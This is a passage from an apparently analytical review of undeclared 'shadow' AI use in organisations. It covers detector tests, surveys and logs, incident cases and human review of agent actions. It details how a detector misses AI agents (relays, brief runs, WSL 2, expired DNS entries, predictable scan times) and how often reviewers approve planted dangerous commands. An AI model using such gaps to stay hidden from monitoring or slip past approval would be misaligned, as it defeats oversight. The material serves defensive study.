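Each case ran for about half a minute, during which Agent Detector scanned three times. Canale and Soulis ran the whole set five times with an ordinary user's permissions and five times as an administrator, and for each permission level they used the result that occurred in most of the five runs. They compared Agent Detector with three simpler methods. The table gives the results with ordinary permissions.

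| Method | Agents found (of 12) | AI components found (of 3) | Harmless programs flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Script-running program with an encrypted connection and a shell | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Any program with an encrypted connection and a shell | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

The list of names found the commercial AI tools running on the laptop but none of the synthetic agents, because those had no product name. Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the npm installation. They missed the agent that used a local model, because it had no outside connection.

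Agent Detector's perfect score is flattering, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They wrote the detector and corrected it twice after seeing its mistakes in this test. An early version wrongly flagged the program with the inherited setting. The next version missed all four agents whose providers share internet addresses with unrelated websites. The final version handles these five cases, but they no longer show how it would do on cases its designers had not seen.

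Two of the twelve agents were detected in only three of the five runs, and 11 were detected with administrator permissions. The sample is also small. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 74% to 100% for Agent Detector and 52% to 98% for the better of the two behavioural rules, so the test can't show which finds more agents. The false alarms about the twins are more convincing evidence, because the argument predicts them.

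### What the detector missed

Canale and Soulis also tested three cases they expected to be difficult, and Agent Detector missed all of them. One agent reached its model through a relay, an intermediate server whose name was not in the catalogue. Another ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan. A third ran in WSL 2, a Linux system inside Windows whose programs do not appear in Windows' lists. The test did not cover agents that run entirely in a supplier's data centre, because they leave no trace on the laptop.

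The short life of DNS cache entries turned out to be a bigger problem for the detector than disguise. Many AI services use a content delivery network, which serves unrelated websites from the same IP addresses, so the detector has to rely on the DNS cache to identify them. Windows deletes OpenAI's entries within a minute and those of Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq within five minutes.

In an experiment that Canale and Soulis ran three times, synthetic agents held a single connection to each of these four services for six minutes. Every agent stayed connected to the end, but the detector could not identify any of the connections after 295 seconds. It normally scans once an hour, so it would usually miss an agent that had been connected to one of these services for twenty minutes. It would not usually miss one connected to Anthropic, because Anthropic publishes its own address range.

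The detector can also overstate use. On the test laptop, it reported two background services, belonging to Claude Desktop and OpenAI's Codex, that run even if nobody opens the applications. An earlier catalogue had reported leftovers of GitHub's command-line agent, which was not installed, because another Copilot product had started using the same folder. Anyone who relies on such a catalogue has to keep it up to date, as antivirus companies do with theirs.

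### Repeated scans

A company that misses an agent in one scan may find it in the next. Canale and Soulis built an agent that made a call every ten seconds and closed its connection five seconds after each one. Their detector reported the agent in 15 of 40 scans run at random intervals, or 38%. With so few scans, the true rate could be from 23% to 54%.

If each scan has probability *p* of finding the agent and the scans are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* scans finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* rounded to one in three, three scans would have a 1 − (2/3)³, or 70%, chance of finding it. Eight scans, about a working day at one an hour, would have a 96% chance.

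These figures are probably too optimistic for a real company, partly because regularly timed scans can miss an agent that runs only briefly. In the main runs, where the timing was regular, the detector found this agent in three of the five ordinary runs and in none of the five administrator runs. The difference was due to timing rather than permissions. The agent closed its last connection about 26 seconds into each run, and the third scan started sometimes just before then and sometimes just after. Similarly, a company that scans at five past every hour will never find an agent that runs for ten minutes from half past. Scanning at random times would solve this.

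Random timing does not help with agents that no scan can detect. Suppose a third of a company's agents are always visible and two thirds run inside WSL 2, where scans can't detect them. Each scan still finds one third of the agents, but always the same third, so eight scans together find one third instead of 96%.

The one-in-three chance also applies only while the agent is working. If it works for one hour a day, an hourly scan has one chance a day to find it, so eight chances take eight days. For an agent whose provider shares its addresses, the detector issues a confident report only if it finds the connection and a shell at the same instant, which happened in 4 of the 40 scans. At that rate, eight independent scans would have a 57% chance of finding the agent, provided the service's name was still in the DNS cache each time.

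### Snyk's figures on connectors and "a third" of AI

Canale and Soulis have not yet run their detector across a real company, but say this is the next step. Snyk, which sells security software to developers and their employers, has figures from a larger number of real work computers.

In Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026), 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. An MCP server uses a standard called the Model Context Protocol to connect an agent to outside tools and data. With one, an agent might read a company's documents or control a browser. Snyk also found that 43% of developers ran two or more AI coding programs and 37% ran three or more.

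Snyk's *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* (2026) counts 4,524 different connector configurations in the same data, nearly as many as the roughly 5,000 developers who had a connector. A central list of approved connectors would be hard to maintain if individual companies have similar variety.

Some of the data comes from early adopters of Snyk's product for securing agents, which the article recommends at the end. These developers are presumably more likely than others to use agents. Snyk did not check the connectors against what employers had approved, so the 50.8% measures how common connectors are among these developers, whether approved or not. Snyk wrote that connectors "may be installed" outside a company's central inventory, but Canale and Soulis cite this as a finding that connectors were installed outside it.

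Snyk's other well-known estimate, from its *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026), is that security teams see about a third of their organisation's AI. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) gives the numbers behind it. Snyk scanned about 1.39 million code repositories, where companies store their software, belonging to 3,044 customer accounts. It found 0.080 AI models per repository, and 0.241 AI components per repository when it also counted connectors, datasets, agent frameworks and other supporting components. Dividing 0.080 by 0.241 gives the estimate of a third.

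Snyk's estimate assumes that security teams list models and nothing else; Snyk did not measure what they see. The calculation would still produce a third if every security team in the sample had a perfect list of all its components. The estimate also covers only AI that developers build into software. The scan found no AI in 902 of the 3,044 accounts, but the staff of those companies may well use chatbots every day.

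The figure therefore supports only the point that a list of models leaves out most parts of an AI system, including those that determine what an agent can reach. It cannot be used to estimate how much an inventory covers.

Snyk also describes the blind spot as "growing fast" in the title of its announcement. Snyk's *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption* (2026), the first edition of the research, found 0.24 models and 0.68 components per repository, so the ratio of components to models rose from 2.8 to 3.0 in six months. Models per repository fell by two thirds over the same period, and companies are unlikely to have removed that many. The second edition, with about six times as many accounts, more likely covered a different mix of repositories, which makes any trend between the two editions unreliable.

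Canale and Soulis have a better argument for expecting growth. An employee who adopts an unapproved application adds one unlisted program, whereas an agent can write scripts, install connectors and set up automations, some of which call models and can create more programs without anyone asking. Suppose a company removes 5% of its unlisted programs each month, while existing ones create new programs equal to 10% of the total. Even if employees add nothing, the total grows by 5% a month and doubles in about 14 months. If the company removes 15% instead, the total levels off.

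Those percentages are illustrative. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of how often programs made by agents create further programs, and they do not claim that any organisation has reached runaway growth. The model mainly shows why detection matters, since a company can deliberately remove a program only after finding it.

### Comparing logs with what people say

Comparing logs with surveys could show whether people over-report or under-report their use of AI. Three studies have both kinds of data, but in each study the log and the survey cover different tools or different people, so none of them settles the question.

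*Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (Ulloa, Butler and colleagues, 2025) compares how often product managers said they used generative AI for work with the number of queries each had sent to Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant. The researchers emailed a survey to 5,111 product managers in one division of Microsoft. Of the 885 who replied, 731 agreed to share their telemetry. Among those without management duties, 62% said they used generative AI daily or almost daily.

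People who reported more frequent use tended to send more queries, but the match was loose. The rank correlation was 0.37, where 1 means that both measures put everyone in the same order. The order by self-report therefore accounts for about 14% (0.37 squared) of the variation in the order by queries.

Part of the mismatch arises because the survey covered all generative AI, while the log covered one product. A manager who used an assistant other than Copilot every day could truthfully answer "daily" and have almost no Copilot queries. "Daily" also covers a wide range of use, since one person might send two queries a day and another fifty. With 62% of people in the same category, the survey could hardly rank them in any detail.

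Unlike the workers in the previous section, who had reasons to keep quiet about AI, Microsoft's staff had reasons to talk it up. One product manager complained that people were flooding channels with minor AI experiences to look relevant, with "more performative posturing than actual innovation". Exaggeration seems especially likely at a company that sells AI and urges its staff to use it. The 154 respondents who did not share their telemetry may also differ from those who did.

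Argonne, a US national laboratory, introduced an internal chatbot called Argo, built on an OpenAI model, in January 2024. For *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization*, Wagman, Dearing and Chetty (2025) analysed Argo's logs for the first eight months, surveyed 66 employees and interviewed 22 of them. The logs showed a small but growing number of users, more of them in science than in operations. In the survey, most people were familiar with generative AI and experimenting with it, but few had made it a regular part of their work.

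The log and survey results broadly agree, but they cover different groups. The logs covered everyone at a laboratory with several thousand staff, while the survey reached volunteers through mailing lists and presentations. Wagman and colleagues grouped the users in the logs by division, so readers can compare scientists with operations staff, but can't compare a person's survey answers with that person's logged use.

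Argonne handles sensitive material and designed Argo not to store questions or answers. The log records the user's name, the time, the model and the number of tokens. This protects the content, but it also prevents the laboratory from using the log to discover that someone was using Argo for a task nobody had assessed.

The most recent study, *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026), comes from JetBrains, which makes software for programmers. It uses records from a company gateway that logs every call to a coding agent. Of 584 engineers who had contributed code to one of the company's main products, 406 made calls between late June and early August 2026 and 178 (30%) made none.

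In a survey of 412 JetBrains employees in the same period, by contrast, only 3% said they had used no AI tool paid for by the company in the past week. The difference could arise without anyone exaggerating, because the survey also asked about chatbots and other assistants, which the gateway does not log. Agarwal and colleagues say that 3% is in line with the company as a whole. If it also held for the 584 engineers, only about 18 of them would have used no such tool in a given week, and most of the 178 would have been using AI that the gateway did not record. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check this against individual engineers' logs.

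The JetBrains survey is more informative about tasks than the gateway, which recorded 3.1 million calls but not their purpose. In 167 assessments of the coding agents, technical staff reported what they had used them for that week. They had used the agent for coding in 63% of these assessments and for something else in 89%, such as analysing data (52%), research (44%) or planning work (39%). An inventory that listed these tools as coding assistants would describe the product accurately but omit much of its use.

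The amount of use also doesn't show how much people get done. Agarwal and colleagues found that, over five weeks, a user at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens as one at the 10th. Yet in a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits (recorded changes to code).

People who report their AI use honestly can still misjudge what it does for them. Agarwal and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been faster. To test reported use properly, researchers would need to ask a narrower question than any of these surveys did, such as how many times someone used one particular assistant last week, and compare the answer with that person's log for the same week.

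Logs can also mislead once employees know that managers look at them. Agarwal and colleagues describe a dashboard at Meta on which employees competed to use the most tokens, until press reports led to its removal. Salesforce has set minimum monthly spending targets. Reports of staff inflating their usage are still anecdotal, but if an engineer leaves an agent running to meet a target, the log entry looks like work.

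## What incident reports reveal about undeclared AI use

Investigations into things that went wrong sometimes show what happened to a piece of work after someone used AI on it, which surveys and computer logs rarely do. Committees take evidence, inspectors read emails, and freedom of information requests uncover letters not written for publication. Readers can then compare the rule, the official account and the practice in a single case.

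The best-known early case is Samsung's. The company banned generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, as Canale and Soulis recall. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 are more complicated, because the organisation had either approved the AI tool in some form or already written a policy for it. They involve an English police force, a US cybersecurity agency and a consultancy working for the Australian government.

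### The football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 the football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no away fans. The city's safety advisory group, a panel that advises the council on events, had decided to exclude them, mainly on the advice of West Midlands Police. The decision caused a political row, and the group met again to reconsider it. In a written report for that meeting, the police described Maccabi's most recent UK match as one against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match had taken place.

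The table shows how the force's account of its AI use changed. Most of the dates come from the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of a House of Commons inquiry.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 September 2025 | A senior officer tells an ethics panel that the force has a written policy on Microsoft Copilot |
| 10 October | A police commander writes to the advisory group, using some material from an AI search |
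| 16 October | The group decides to exclude away fans |
| 24 October | The group meets again, with the report that mentions the West Ham match |
| 1 December | The chief constable, Craig Guildford, tells MPs that the match came from "social media scraping", not AI |
| 6 January 2026 | Guildford tells MPs that the force does not use AI and that the match came from a Google search |
| 12 January | Guildford writes to MPs that the match came from Copilot |

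The force's rule on Copilot at the time is less clear than it should be. The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, found the September entry in the ethics panel's minutes. According to the minutes, the policy set out who could have Copilot and what they could use it for, and the force planned to give it to office staff but not to frontline officers. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th February 2026* (2026) records Karen Bradley, who chairs the committee, telling the Commons that the force was considering AI at the time but had not authorised it. Both accounts can be true, since a force can write a policy before it lets anyone use the tool. Either way, the force had a document on what Copilot could be used for months before its chief told Parliament that it did not use AI.

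A separate inspection uncovered the AI use. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, reported the findings to the home secretary in a letter, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*. His inspectors interviewed 20 people, including Guildford, who told them that the force had not used AI for the report. Another interviewee from the force said that the match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination", meaning a falsehood made up by the software. Guildford corrected his evidence to MPs two days before Cooke's letter appeared.

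The committee concluded that Guildford had not misled it on purpose, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence on 6 January. But people inside the force had disclosed it by then, and the committee blamed him for not asking, citing "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity". His denial was sincere, but it described work-as-imagined, because he was relying on what the people who had done the work, or their managers, had told him.

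Guildford said he had been advised that the match came from a Google search. The published record does not show who advised him or whether that person knew this was wrong. Someone who types a question into Copilot may think of it as searching, and Cooke's own letter calls Copilot a "search tool". An honest person could therefore say they had not used AI but had looked something up online.

The invented West Ham match can't have caused the original decision to exclude the fans, because it reached the advisory group eight days later, although one MP described the case in the Commons debate as the first in which a public body had used an invented AI answer to make a decision. AI material did reach the group earlier, in the letter of 10 October, and the committee traced some of the force's main claims about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam to a Copilot query. It based this on confidential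 evidence and did not say exactly which claims.

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the written report and attributes only one, a West Ham match that never took place, to Copilot. At least one of the others has a human explanation. The report said that Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam, but the Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 to the force as the number in Paris for an Israeli national team match. Guildford later called the 5,000 a "professional assumption". Cooke thought that confirmation bias had shaped the force's overall case, and found that some of the report had never passed through the force's intelligence unit. The committee found that the report's false claims about Maccabi fans also came partly from AI. But people were exaggerating too, and a normal check of sources should have caught both kinds of error. Bradley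 pointed out that a phone call to the Metropolitan Police would have shown that there had been no West Ham match.

Guildford retired in January. Scott Green, the acting chief constable, quickly ordered staff to stop using Copilot until the force had guidelines in place, according to The JC, and referred the matter to the Independent Office for Police Conduct, the police watchdog. In an August update, the IOPC (2026) said it was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other officers for possible misconduct. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

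The inspectorate's full report followed in September. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the inspectorate recommends that chief constables put firm quality checks on any intelligence that staff produce with AI. It also recommends new guidance under which members of safety advisory groups declare where they have used AI. This rule would also depend on declaration, but the people declaring would be those closest to the work, who are more likely than a chief constable to know whether AI was used.

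### An exception for the acting director

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends US government networks. Its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, blocked ChatGPT for most staff in 2025. The department's approved tools included its own chatbot, DHSChat, which keeps documents inside federal networks. Madhu Gottumukkala, who became CISA's acting director that May, asked for permission to use ChatGPT soon after arriving and received it.

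In January 2026 Politico, citing four unnamed department officials, reported that Gottumukkala, CISA's acting director, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT (article reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *CISA Acting Director Reportedly Uploaded Sensitive Government Documents to Public ChatGPT Instance*, 2026). The documents were not secret but were marked "for official use only". The officials said that security software had flagged the uploads, with several warnings in the first week of August alone. Two of them said that senior officials had then reviewed whether the uploads had done any harm. Politico could not find out what the review concluded.

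CISA gives a different account. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk reporter Hansen, the agency said Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". It dated the last use to mid-July, before the August warnings. Both accounts could be true if the software, or the people reading its alerts, dealt with the July uploads late, but nobody has said publicly that this happened.

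Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT, so this was not shadow AI in the usual sense. An inventory that listed ChatGPT under a temporary exception would have been accurate. The dispute is over what the exception covered and what went into the chatbot. In a letter to Gottumukkala, Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked what the "short-term and limited" scope of the use had been, and then, "What was the actual scope?" (Grassley, 2026). He also requested a list of the uploaded documents and the findings of the review.

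By the end of February the department had moved Gottumukkala to a job at its headquarters, according to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026). Other controversies had arisen by then, including a reported failed polygraph test and an attempt to remove the agency's chief information officer, so the timing doesn't show that the uploads led to the move.

The monitoring seems to have worked better here than anything did in Birmingham. The software detected the undeclared uploads, and officials followed up within weeks. The public learned of the incident about five months later, and only because officials talked to a reporter.

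### References that did not exist

Deloitte used AI without declaring it in a report for the Australian government. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations gave the firm a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive, to review a system that penalises jobseekers. Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune that the finished report cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

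In a letter of 2 September, Deloitte (2025) wrote that the department had agreed to the use of ChatGPT-based tools, which the department licensed and hosted, to help analyse computer code. That is a different task from finding references or quoting judges. Deloitte also had an internal policy on telling clients about its use of AI and acknowledged not following it, according to the repayment request quoted in HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*.

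If the references came from the approved tools, this was a use gap, and if they came from another chatbot, it was a tool gap as well. The client was badly placed to notice either because it had already assessed and approved an AI tool for the project, so it had reason to think it knew where AI was being used.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations learned of the errors from a journalist. In an email the department has released, deputy secretary Tania Rishniw told Deloitte that a journalist had questioned the report's references, and she asked for a response by the end of the day.

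Deloitte issued a corrected version, with the references done by hand, and repaid A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract's value. In December 2025 officials told senators that the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the government's list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The department has also added clauses on AI to its standard work orders. Where a government body allows AI, these clauses require the supplier to use only systems the body has approved, check the quality of their output and keep detailed records of their use.

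The clause on approved systems might not have prevented this case, because the department had approved a system and the errors arose in a task the approval didn't cover. Naming the permitted tasks in each approval would help. The requirement to keep records is more useful, because it lets the client inspect something other than the supplier's account.

### IBM's breach figures

Cases like these don't show how often such incidents happen, so people who want a number usually turn to IBM's annual study of data breaches. According to Canale and Soulis's summary of the 2025 edition, one in five breached organisations reported a breach involving shadow AI. The average breach cost $670,000 more where there was a lot of shadow AI. Only 37% of organisations had a policy for managing AI or finding unapproved uses of it.

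The one-in-five figure covers only organisations that had already suffered a breach. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 companies have a breach in a given year, and shadow AI plays a part in 20 of those breaches. The figure would be one in five, but only 2% of all the companies would have had a breach involving shadow AI.

"Involving" is also a weaker word than "caused by". Canale and Soulis write in one place that a fifth of organisations reported a breach "involving shadow AI" and in another that they suffered one "due to" it. A breach involves AI if the stolen files include chatbot transcripts, even when the thief got in with a stolen password.

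Organisations can report only the AI they find. If only the 37% with policies could recognise shadow AI in a breach, the one in five that reported it would all come from that group, and more than half of the organisations able to detect the problem would have had it (20 out of 37). This assumption is extreme, since an organisation can discover shadow AI without a policy, but it shows how much the reported figure could depend on organisations' ability to detect it.

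IBM's $670,000 figure is the difference in the average cost of a breach between organisations with high levels of shadow AI and those with little or none. The comparison was not randomised, so the groups probably differ in other ways that affect the cost.

Company size alone could produce the difference in breach costs that IBM reports. Suppose a breach costs a large company $6 million and a small one $3 million, whether or not staff use unapproved chatbots. If large companies make up 60% of the group with high shadow AI use but only 38% of the other group, the average costs are $4.80 million and $4.14 million. The difference is $660,000, almost exactly IBM's figure, even though shadow AI has no effect on costs in this example.

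Weak security in general could also explain the higher cost, because a company that doesn't know which chatbots its staff use may not know about its old servers either. The cause could also run the other way, because expensive breaches bring longer investigations, which turn up more unapproved software. A fairer comparison would match companies by size, industry and the kind of data stolen. Shadow AI may well make breaches more expensive, for instance by spreading copies of data to places nobody thinks to check, but a company that bans it should not expect to save $670,000 on its next breach.

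### Why the cases say little about frequency

An AI error becomes a public incident only if someone checks the work and finds the error, and someone connects it to AI. If people produce *N* documents with AI, a share *e* contain a serious error, outsiders discover a share *c* of those errors, and a share *t* of the discovered errors are traced to AI, the number of visible incidents is *N* × *e* × *c* × *t*, and only this product is public, not the individual factors.

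Suppose that a city council's staff write 10,000 internal reports with AI and that 1% contain a serious error. Outsiders discover two of those 100 errors and trace one to AI, so one incident becomes public. Lawyers in the same city file 1,000 court documents written with AI, and 1% of these also contain a serious error. The opposing side looks up the cases cited and discovers nine of the 10 errors. It attributes all nine to AI, because a citation to a judgment that doesn't exist is hard to explain otherwise. Going by public incidents, the lawyers look nine times as careless as the council, although they made a tenth as many errors.

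The number of court filings with invented citations is a poor measure of how lawyers compare with other professions, because courts are unusually good at exposing this kind of mistake. Each side has a paid opponent who benefits from finding it. A hospital's board papers or a manufacturer's market research have no reader with that incentive.

All three cases were of a kind likely to be exposed. Dutch officers, newspapers and a parliamentary committee all had reason to doubt the police report. Deloitte's report was on a public website, where anyone could look up the references. All three cases also involve governments, which answer to legislatures and are subject to freedom of information laws. A private company that found an invented reference in a consultant's report could ask for its money back without anyone else hearing of it.

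Tracing an error to AI can depend on one person disclosing that they used it. If the interviewee had not mentioned Copilot to the inspectors, the error about the West Ham match might still be attributed to a bad Google search.

An absence of incidents is just as hard to interpret. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues observed no major incidents at the 27 Australian infrastructure companies whose managers they interviewed, although some managers estimated that 80 or 90% of people used shadow AI. This may be partly because the informal use was mostly people asking public chatbots questions. The interviews gave no evidence of agents or of AI in safety-critical work.

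Zero incidents among 27 companies puts a rough upper limit on the rate. If one company in ten had suffered a major incident, a random sample of 27 would have only about a 6% chance (0.9²⁷) of including none of them. But this sample was not random, because the researchers recruited interviewees through professional networks, and the calculation assumes that the managers knew about any incident and were willing to mention it. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues also warn that shadow AI leaves no records from which investigators could reconstruct an incident, so a company could have one and never learn that AI was involved.

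### Where an AI mistake gets reported

Organisations could learn of more errors if the people who made or noticed them had somewhere to report them. Some reporting channels exist, mostly for security. Homeland Security's policy requires officials to investigate when staff expose official-use documents, and the same process applies whether the document went to a chatbot or the wrong email address. Australian infrastructure companies must by law report cyber incidents.

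A football match invented by an AI tool fits none of these channels because it exposes no data and compromises no system. The person who spots it may see it as an embarrassing mistake to correct quietly. The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents will not help much either, since it covers only high-risk systems and is unlikely ever to apply to a consultant's list of references.

The closest figure for how many organisations give staff a way to report wrong AI answers is IBM's 37%, the share with policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI. These policies need not include a reporting channel, so the share with a working one is probably lower.

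People also need a reason to use a reporting channel. The West Midlands staff member now faces a gross misconduct investigation, partly for allegedly doing nothing after the false information got in. Colleagues could conclude that they should speak up sooner, or that they should never mention Copilot. The risk of the second conclusion is the usual argument for reporting schemes that do not punish the person who reports.

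Public databases collect incidents from outside the organizations involved, so they miss those that never become public. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, but its entry on CISA consists of a single Politico article, which exists because four officials were willing to talk to a reporter.

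## Whether the required human review takes place

An organisation can approve an AI system and list it correctly without knowing whether anyone checks its output. Rules often depend on that check. An employer's policy may require a person to approve every letter an assistant drafts, and the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In the Melbourne survey, two thirds of AI users admitted having relied on output without evaluating it. A phone call would have exposed the invented football match in Birmingham. Neither example shows how well people review output when a rule requires it. Usage logs and experiments with planted errors come closer to showing this.

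### What the EU AI Act asks of a reviewer

The Act splits responsibility for human oversight between the provider and the deployer. In its current official wording, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion automatically. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

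Neither article requires a person to check every output. The only rule of that kind covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though police and border authorities can be exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. For other high-risk systems, an employer that gave a trained recruiter the power to overrule a hiring tool could argue that it had complied, even if the recruiter had never used that power.

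The two articles don't mention time or caseload either. "Necessary support" may include enough hours for the job, but Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026), in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, argue that a reviewer needs time and information as well as competence and authority. They add that competence fades unless reviewers regularly do substantive checks and see the AI fail. A provider could partly fill the gap by capping the number of cases per reviewer in its instructions, which deployers have to follow.

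Firms often offer weak evidence of oversight. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. Regulators have not yet had to choose between these tests because the oversight duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

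### How often people approve what an agent proposes

Coding agents provide the best usage data because they record each request for permission and the user's answer. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, lets the model Claude edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it used to ask permission each time, but Anthropic began changing that default in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of the requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

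Anthropic thinks that many users click "approve" by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't show whether they do. Suppose that 3 of every 100 requests should be refused. A perfect reviewer refuses those three and approves 97%. Someone who refuses three at random without reading any also approves 97%, and will usually let all the bad ones through. The rise from 93% to 97% is similarly ambiguous, because users may have paid less attention or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands.

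Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But a plan is partly a matter of taste, so a user can reject a sound one because they want something else.

The users' settings are more informative than the 97%, which covers only the occasions when Claude still asked for permission. By June 2026, 62% of the users had at some point either switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

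People who switch off approval may still oversee the work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which the user interrupted Claude rose from 5% to 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble.

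That is a reasonable reading, though not all interruptions are oversight. About a third supplied missing context or corrections, while 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more steering. In data from other companies' software built on Claude, a person was involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, where more could go wrong unnoticed. Anthropic considers both figures upper bounds.

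In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about seven types of AI agent action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code review can miss harmful actions because the finished code may show no sign that, for example, the agent uploaded a password file while writing it.

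Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users probably hear of more problems and also approve more, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how much and how long people had used agents. This casts doubt on Article 14's reliance on overseers being aware of automation bias. The respondents are not a representative sample, and 380 of the 583 submissions failed the researchers' screening for bots, duplicates and careless answers.

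Sometimes reviewers don't see what they need to judge an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of file accidents involving agents. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the agent did ask, but the request showed only a command, not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

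### What reviewers catch when researchers plant errors

To measure how many bad requests people let through, someone has to know which ones are bad. The simplest way is to plant them.

For its August publication, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Their own files were not at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most human approvals with an automatic check.

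Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests did not detect. The instructions had warned that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants caught 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a form asking reviewers whether they were satisfied would have been of little use.

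In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues gave 2,784 online workers the sole task of checking greenhouse gas figures, supposedly extracted by AI, against tables from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and put errors in some of them. Workers saw one figure at a time, with the question "Is this correct?"

| Study | Error to notice | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
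| Anthropic | One dangerous command among permission requests | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Defect in code that had passed its tests | 39% |
| Beck and colleagues | Figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |
| Beck and colleagues | Figure from the wrong year or category | 77% |
| Beck and colleagues | Mistyped figure | 82% |

A single detection rate for human review could not summarise these results. People did well when the right answer was on the same screen and they only had to compare two numbers, but much worse when they had to understand a rule. The dangerous command was also harder for testers to catch because the request interrupted another task they were trying to finish and was the only bad one of the session, whereas more than half of the scored figures in the greenhouse gas experiment were wrong.

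### Workload, past accuracy and expertise

People seem to review requests less carefully after a long run of them. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic doesn't state whether it assigned the timing at random, so some of the drop could come from differences between testers who had long sessions and those who didn't.

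Extra work after spotting an error also discourages people from reporting it. Beck and colleagues required half their workers, chosen at random, to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This group marked fewer figures as wrong and missed more errors. It also wrongly marked fewer correct figures, so its overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%). An employer that wants staff to override the AI should be wary of requiring a form each time. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect, though it was only 75p.

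The effect of an AI's past accuracy is less clear. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The experiment partly supports this. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a task the agent did correctly came in between. Only 18 people contributed to this comparison.

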